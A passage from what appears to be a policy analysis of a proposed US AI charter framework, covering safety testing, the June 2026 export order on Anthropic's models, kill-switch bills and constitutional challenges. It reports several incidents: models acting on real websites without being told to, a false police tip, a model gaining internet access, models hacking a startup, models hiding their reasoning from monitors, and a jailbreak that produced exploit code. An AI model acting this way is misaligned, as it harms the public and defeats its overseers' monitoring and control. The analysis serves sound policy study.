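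That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that testers are also losing one of their best tools, the ability to check the reasoning many models write out as they work for signs of trouble. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

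A tester who applied the requirement to "demonstrate safety" literally might have to reject every frontier model. Officials would probably ask instead whether a new model was much more dangerous than those already on sale. That test is workable, but a series of models could each pass it while being slightly more dangerous than the one before. The Authority could limit this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline instead of with the latest competitor.

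Government tests are still useful because they can show that a model is dangerous, even if they can't show that it is safe. A company that has spent billions on a model has good reasons not to look too hard for dangers itself. After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Testers with a legal right to such material would not need the company's permission to see it.

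### Incidents before release

Even a perfect test at release would have missed several of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026. Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, while the company was evaluating it or using it internally. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

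In one case in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The incident, covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), took two months to come to light, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so federal approval would have come about nine months before the incident. A rule about how a company may connect a model to the internet during a test would have been a more useful safeguard.

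OpenAI had a similar problem with an unreleased model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Jayapal wants oversight to begin before release. In The Capitol Forum, she calls for "meaningful oversight at every single stage". A charter binds the company, so an inspector could treat a break-in by an unreleased model as a breach of the company's duty to prevent public harm. But the testing powers that Broadband Breakfast describes cover systems awaiting release or "in use". It is unclear whether a model used only by the developer's own engineers would count.

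Continuous oversight would help only if inspectors could see what was happening. Anthropic had its own records and still took two months to find and report the false tip. An inspector who visited once a quarter would probably not have found it sooner. The Authority would need live access to some of the company's monitoring, a short deadline for reporting incidents, and enforceable rules for keeping models in training away from outside systems.

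OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes on sale. A federal review before internal use would have to be limited to the most powerful models, because developers train too many small experimental ones for officials to approve each.

### The June 2026 order

The government has already forced a company to withdraw a leading AI model, without a charter system or any law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

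According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a general way to do so. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way. They had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

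On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The Associated Press (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

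Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

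- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's export regulations let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without sending the software abroad, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners regardless of their nationality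 or any link to intelligence work.

The department could point to the broad definition of "technology" in its own rules. According to an analysis in Lawfare, controlled "technology" arguably includes a model's answers if they contain the information someone needs for a cyberattack. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

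No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned.

The government relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

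Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. They also report that OpenAI, which had received no such order, delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

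### What each side learned from the order

Supporters of broad government discretion can argue that the order worked. Officials acted three days after the release, while Congress would have needed months to pass even a short bill. Less than three weeks after the order, the public had the model back with a better filter. Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models when he announced the order's withdrawal, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording implies that the risks had changed since 12 June.

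Anthropic replies that the order did little for security. When it repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. If Anthropic was right, the government took one product off the market but left others with the same capability on sale.

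Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company wanted Congress to let officials block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* observes that both sides accept that the government may restrict dangerous AI. They disagree about how serious the danger must be and what process officials must follow.

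Other critics also objected to the process. Bullock, who favors federal safety rules, writes that even if the danger was real, the order amounted to a licensing system without due process. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, a lawyer for Legion LegalTech, as saying the government had shut off commercial technology "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

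Some people also suspected Lutnick's motives. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) mentions "bad blood" between Anthropic and the administration after the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Nothing public proves that Lutnick acted out of spite, but outsiders could not rule it out because he had published neither his evidence nor a threshold for acting.

Opponents of Jayapal's charter can fairly ask why Congress should give officials more power after this, but officials already have a version of that power, and a statute could limit it. For example, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act come with a finding, a time limit and a quick hearing. Jayapal's inspectors could act "by direct order", and Broadband Breakfast's description mentions no hearing for the company before or after, so a bill should include one.

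The June events also weaken the case for her ban on any scenario in which a model could facilitate crime. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model that nobody can trick. If a single successful trick justified a shutdown, inspectors could close any AI company they chose.

### Hosted models

A leading model is fairly easy to stop because it runs in a data center and most users reach it over the internet. OpenAI says its central control system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic turned off Fable on the day the letter arrived. The order also had to take effect at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offered the model to their own cloud customers.

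Others besides Jayapal support the idea of an emergency switch. A co-founder of Anthropic told the BBC in September that the law might need to require one, according to AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026). That same week, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to explore the idea and said President Trump was doing nothing about the problem (AFP, *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

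A bipartisan House bill has a more detailed plan. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited a case in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without being told to. The secretary of homeland security would decide when to act, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

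The possible triggers for a shutdown order include an AI system that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Officials could slow a model down or restrict what it does before shutting it off. Companies would also have to be able to suspend individual accounts and risky uses. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

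Jayapal should copy the graduated response. Anthropic had to cut off every Fable user in June because it could not separate foreigners from Americans. If a hospital relies on a model to write patient records and a criminal uses the same model to attack a bank, the best order would stop the criminal and let the hospital keep using it. Inspectors who could only shut a model down completely might hesitate to do so, or do a lot of damage when they did.

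A hacker who forged an inspector's order might shut down services that millions of people use, so the company should have to confirm each order through a separate channel. That would take longer than 35 seconds, but probably only by a few minutes.

### Published weights and foreign models

A shutdown order can't recall an open model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further.

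Officials would still have some control over the largest open models. In 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Most American businesses that wanted to use such a model would rent cloud servers to run it, and the government could order cloud companies to stop hosting it. The Charter Authority could do this most easily if infrastructure companies needed charters too, which the framework leaves unclear. But an order to American cloud companies would not affect a server in Singapore, and small models can run on a laptop.

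For an American open model, government testing would therefore matter more than the shutdown power. The Authority would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, as a criminal might use it, and a model that passed could stay open.

Neither power would stop developers abroad from publishing open models. Anthropic says Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable's demonstration in June. The export order did not apply to Kimi K2.7. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters that there was "still a question mark" over how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

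## Whether Congress could pass it and courts would uphold it

Jayapal could fix many of the framework's problems when she turns it into a bill, but the bill would need Republican support. Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A Senate minority can still block most bills with a filibuster unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, counts Democrats four votes short of 60, even after they took nine seats from Republicans in November.

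President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. He has so far preferred a voluntary accord with the companies, and his adviser David Sacks attacked even Amodei's much narrower plan.

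The Monopoly Data Tax might get around the filibuster, because budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by a simple majority. Most of the charter would not qualify, since reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Trump would still have to sign a reconciliation bill.

### What Democratic leaders want

AI was a major issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the party's leader, Chuck Schumer, and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan". He called for outside evaluation of AI, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules to hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves.

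Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, developer liability and a joint congressional committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) quotes his complaint that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor Van Hollen's plan, as reported, includes charters.

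Van Hollen came closest to Jayapal's agenda when he called for the full Senate to consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bipartisan bill to stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version 16 to 6 in 2022, but Schumer, then the majority leader, never brought it to a floor vote. Jayapal's own platform bill failed in the same Congress, although Democrats held both chambers and the presidency.

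Schumer won again on 1 December. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that Van Hollen got 12 votes. Mesa describes a plan for Schumer's first 100 days that starts with health care and tariffs.

Jayapal's proposal also competes with many other technology initiatives for her colleagues' attention. Democrats are preparing a large number of bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has already published *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), which covers infrastructure, competition, safety, jobs and national security. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech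 Investigations Agenda* (2026).

Democrats were split in June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The election has since strengthened those who want tougher rules. On 19 November, Trahan outlined changes to the FRONTIER Act that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes a reporter who thinks Democrats may now hold out for more instead of accepting concessions negotiated in the old Congress. That would help Jayapal on safety, but it would not make a breakup of Amazon much more likely.

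Jayapal has proposed a framework rather than a bill, so it can't have cosponsors. No senator appears to have adopted it, and she does not seem to have set a date for introducing a bill. Elizabeth Warren would be an obvious partner, given her own charter bill. In the House, a full version would probably go to at least four committees, because it covers antitrust, commerce, labor and taxes. Jayapal sits on the Judiciary Committee, where a Democratic chair could give her a hearing without any Republican votes. Congress is very unlikely to pass the whole framework before 2029. Federal testing has a better chance, since Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed a bipartisan version.

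### What voters want

The public would probably support stricter rules of some kind. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

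Neither result measures support for charters. A parent who wants age checks on chatbots and a programmer who wants to break up Amazon could both say the government has done too little. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about their electricity bills. Pollsters could measure support better by describing the charter, including its likely costs, and asking people to choose between it and a narrower law.

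### Hundreds of charters in Congress

Even if the bill passed, Congress might struggle to carry it out. In August 2025 the research firm CB Insights counted 498 private AI companies worldwide worth $1 billion or more. If about 60% were American, roughly 300 American companies would need Congress's approval. So would publicly traded companies such as Microsoft and foreign companies that do business in the United States.

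All 300 companies would need a first charter when the law took effect, and all 300 charters would expire together ten years later. Congress passed 274 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined, so approving 300 charters would equal more than two years of legislation. Averaged over the ten-year terms, the charters would require 30 votes a year, adding more than a fifth to Congress's output of 137 laws a year. If another 50 companies passed the $1 billion mark each year, the long-run average would be at least 80 votes a year.

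A broad definition of "AI company" would make the system unworkable. More than 2,000 listed American companies are worth at least $1 billion, and most of them use AI somewhere. If they all needed charters, Congress would have to hold over 200 votes a year.

Opponents could also use up the Senate's time. After senators vote to end a filibuster, they can still debate for up to 30 hours, so 30 contested charters could take 900 hours, or about 112 eight-hour days. Mesa describes a bipartisan proposal to cut the 30 hours to 12, which would reduce the total to 45 days, but the change needs 67 votes.

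Congress could approve charters in batches instead. In fall 2025, the Senate changed its practice so it could confirm the president's nominees in groups, and that October it approved 107 in a single vote. Three batches of that size would cover all 300 companies, but few senators would look closely at any one company.

A president who disliked an AI company could also veto its charter, even if the company had passed every safety test. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't change people's legal rights without sending the measure to the president, so each charter, or batch of charters, would have to become a law.

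### Lobbying and accountability

A company that needed a vote of Congress to stay in business would have a strong reason to please all 535 members, and its competitors would have a reason to lobby against it. The AI industry already has a political group, Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

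Congress has considered before whether to renew the charters of powerful companies. It gave the first Bank of the United States a 20-year charter in 1791 and refused to renew it in 1811, by one vote in the House and the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The second bank, which also had a 20-year charter, lent money to many members of Congress and paid Senator Daniel Webster as a lawyer. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for it in 1832. The next year, while the bank was fighting for its survival, Webster wrote to its president that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual". The bank lost its federal charter in 1836.

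The best argument for these votes is that elected politicians should answer for decisions this important. Voters can remove a member of Congress who approves a dangerous company, but not an official at the Charter Authority. Republicans make the same argument for the REINS Act, which would require Congress to approve every major federal regulation. Nearly all House Democrats voted against that bill in 2023.

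Accountability works better for a few famous companies than for hundreds of obscure ones, because voters might remember how their senator voted on OpenAI's charter but not on a little-known company's. Congress could raise the threshold to $100 billion and leave companies below it to the Authority.

Letting Congress object to the Authority's decisions within a fixed period would save more time, but Congress would rarely stop one. It has had a similar power over large arms sales for decades and has never blocked a sale that way, partly because presidents can veto the objection. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Congress failed to override him.

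### The commerce power

Challengers would probably start with their weakest argument, that the Constitution gives Congress no power to license AI companies. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and a chatbot that people in all fifty states use over the internet is plainly part of it. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court even let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because many growers together could affect the national market. The same reasoning would probably cover a hospital that builds a model for its own doctors.

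The companies could cite *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which five justices said the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance. But a charter would apply to companies that had already chosen to enter the AI business.

Congress has also imposed something close to Jayapal's ownership rules before. A 1935 law required the holding companies that controlled many of the country's electric and gas utilities to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and broke up the largest ones. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the breakup rules as a regulation of interstate commerce.

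### Permission to speak

The First Amendment is a greater danger to the charter. A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and courts almost never allow one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut a newspaper for printing scandalous material. A company that lost its charter because of what its chatbot told people would argue that its case is similar.

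Closing a company for reasons unrelated to speech would be legally safer. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where an investigator had seen prostitution, because the law had nothing to do with books. The Authority could use the same reasoning to defend closing an AI company that hid a security breach or refused to bargain with a union.

Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether those choices would still be expression if the company left them to AI.

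The government would have its best chance in court with tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a virus or break into a bank's computers. In 1979, a federal judge accepted a similar restraint even on an ordinary publication, stopping the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the order.

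The procedure for approving AI systems could also face a challenge under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which allowed officials to review films before release only if they decided quickly, went to court promptly to defend a refusal, and proved that the First Amendment didn't protect the film. Jayapal's proposal would instead require the company to show that its system is safe. If judges treated chatbot answers as speech, they might strike down that requirement, so a bill should set a short deadline for decisions and put the burden of proof on the government wherever the test concerns the content of a model's answers.

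Approval by Congress would be even harder to defend under *Freedman*, because Congress has no deadline and need not give reasons. If Congress never voted on a company's approval, the company could argue that the law let politicians silence it at will. This is probably the strongest constitutional objection to the framework, but it depends on whether the company is speaking, which is unsettled.

The ban on eating disorder content for children might not survive in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, saying the state could not create new categories of forbidden speech for children. A rule against designs that make children emotionally dependent would be easier to defend, because it regulates how the product works rather than a particular message.

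### Forced sales

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If Amazon had to sell its models or its cloud business, it could argue that the government had taken the difference between a fair price and the lower price it got in a forced sale.

Suppose Amazon's models would fetch $20 billion in an orderly sale, but only $8 billion if the law set a six-month deadline and barred the other big cloud companies from bidding. Amazon would lose $12 billion. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the kind of government action involved. Judges also usually compare the loss with the value of the whole property. Amazon was worth more than $2 trillion in late 2025, so a $12 billion loss would be about half a percent of the company's value.

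Precedent is also against Amazon. In the 1946 utilities case, the Court rejected the holding company's claim that the breakup took its property. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected TikTok's takings claim against a law that banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. Amazon's claim would probably fail too, especially if Congress gave Amazon two or three years to complete the sale or let it distribute shares in the new company to its shareholders.

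A developer with no other business would have a stronger claim to compensation, because without a charter it could lose everything. But in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a brewer after the state banned alcohol and made his brewery almost worthless. Modern courts protect owners somewhat better, mostly in cases about land. A developer would have a poor case if it broke known safety terms, and a better one if the government closed it on the law's first day, before it could apply for a charter.

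The Monopoly Data Tax would face its own legal problem if it applied to gains from many years ago. The Supreme Court allowed a tax change to reach back about a year in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). Four years later, it stopped the government from making a former coal company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier. A tax on future gains would be much easier to defend in court.

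### Refusals aimed at one company

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversion.

An AI company refused a charter would struggle to use the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. If Congress didn't vote on the charter, there would be no law to challenge. Even a law that named the company would violate the ban only if it inflicted punishment, and courts have usually accepted that such laws had other purposes. In 1998, a federal appeals court upheld restrictions on the businesses that the Bell telephone companies could enter, although the law listed those companies by name. In 2018, another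 appeals court let Congress ban software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, from federal computers because the ban was meant to protect the government's networks.

A company would have a better chance in court if members of Congress openly said they were punishing it for past conduct or for criticizing them. A revocation by the Charter Authority would be easier to fight because the company could demand notice, evidence and a hearing.

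### Delegation and the president's control

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy program 6–3. The Charter Authority could probably survive a challenge on this ground even if Congress gave it only fairly general instructions to protect safety and competition.

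The bank model gives Jayapal's proposal less legal support than she might expect. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld broad federal power over failing savings and loan associations, even though Congress had given officials few explicit standards. The Court reasoned that banking was an old, heavily regulated business with familiar problems. Frontier AI is not, so Congress should write more detailed standards for it than it did for those lenders.

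Leaving "AI company" undefined would cause more trouble than a vague safety standard. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political importance. The Authority would probably lose in court if it decided for itself that every bank and hospital using AI needed a charter. Judges would also interpret "AI company" themselves, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

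Congress might want to protect the Authority's leaders from dismissal so that a president could not use charters to reward allies. It probably could not protect a single director. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the consumer finance agency's sole director for any reason. Protections for members of a commission used to be more likely to survive in court, because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had let Congress bar the president from firing FTC members without good cause.

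*Trump v. Slaughter* put that protection against removal in doubt. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 without claiming she had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court allowed her removal in September while it took up the case, and at oral argument that December most justices sounded ready to side with the president. Jayapal should assume a president could fire anyone who ran the Authority. The OCC is no better a model, since the president can already remove its head.

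Congress could still limit what a loyal appointee could do. It could write the grounds for refusing a charter into the law and require the Authority to publish its reasons and evidence. It could also let both the company and state attorneys general challenge decisions in court, so that companies could contest a politically motivated refusal and states could contest a charter granted as a favor.
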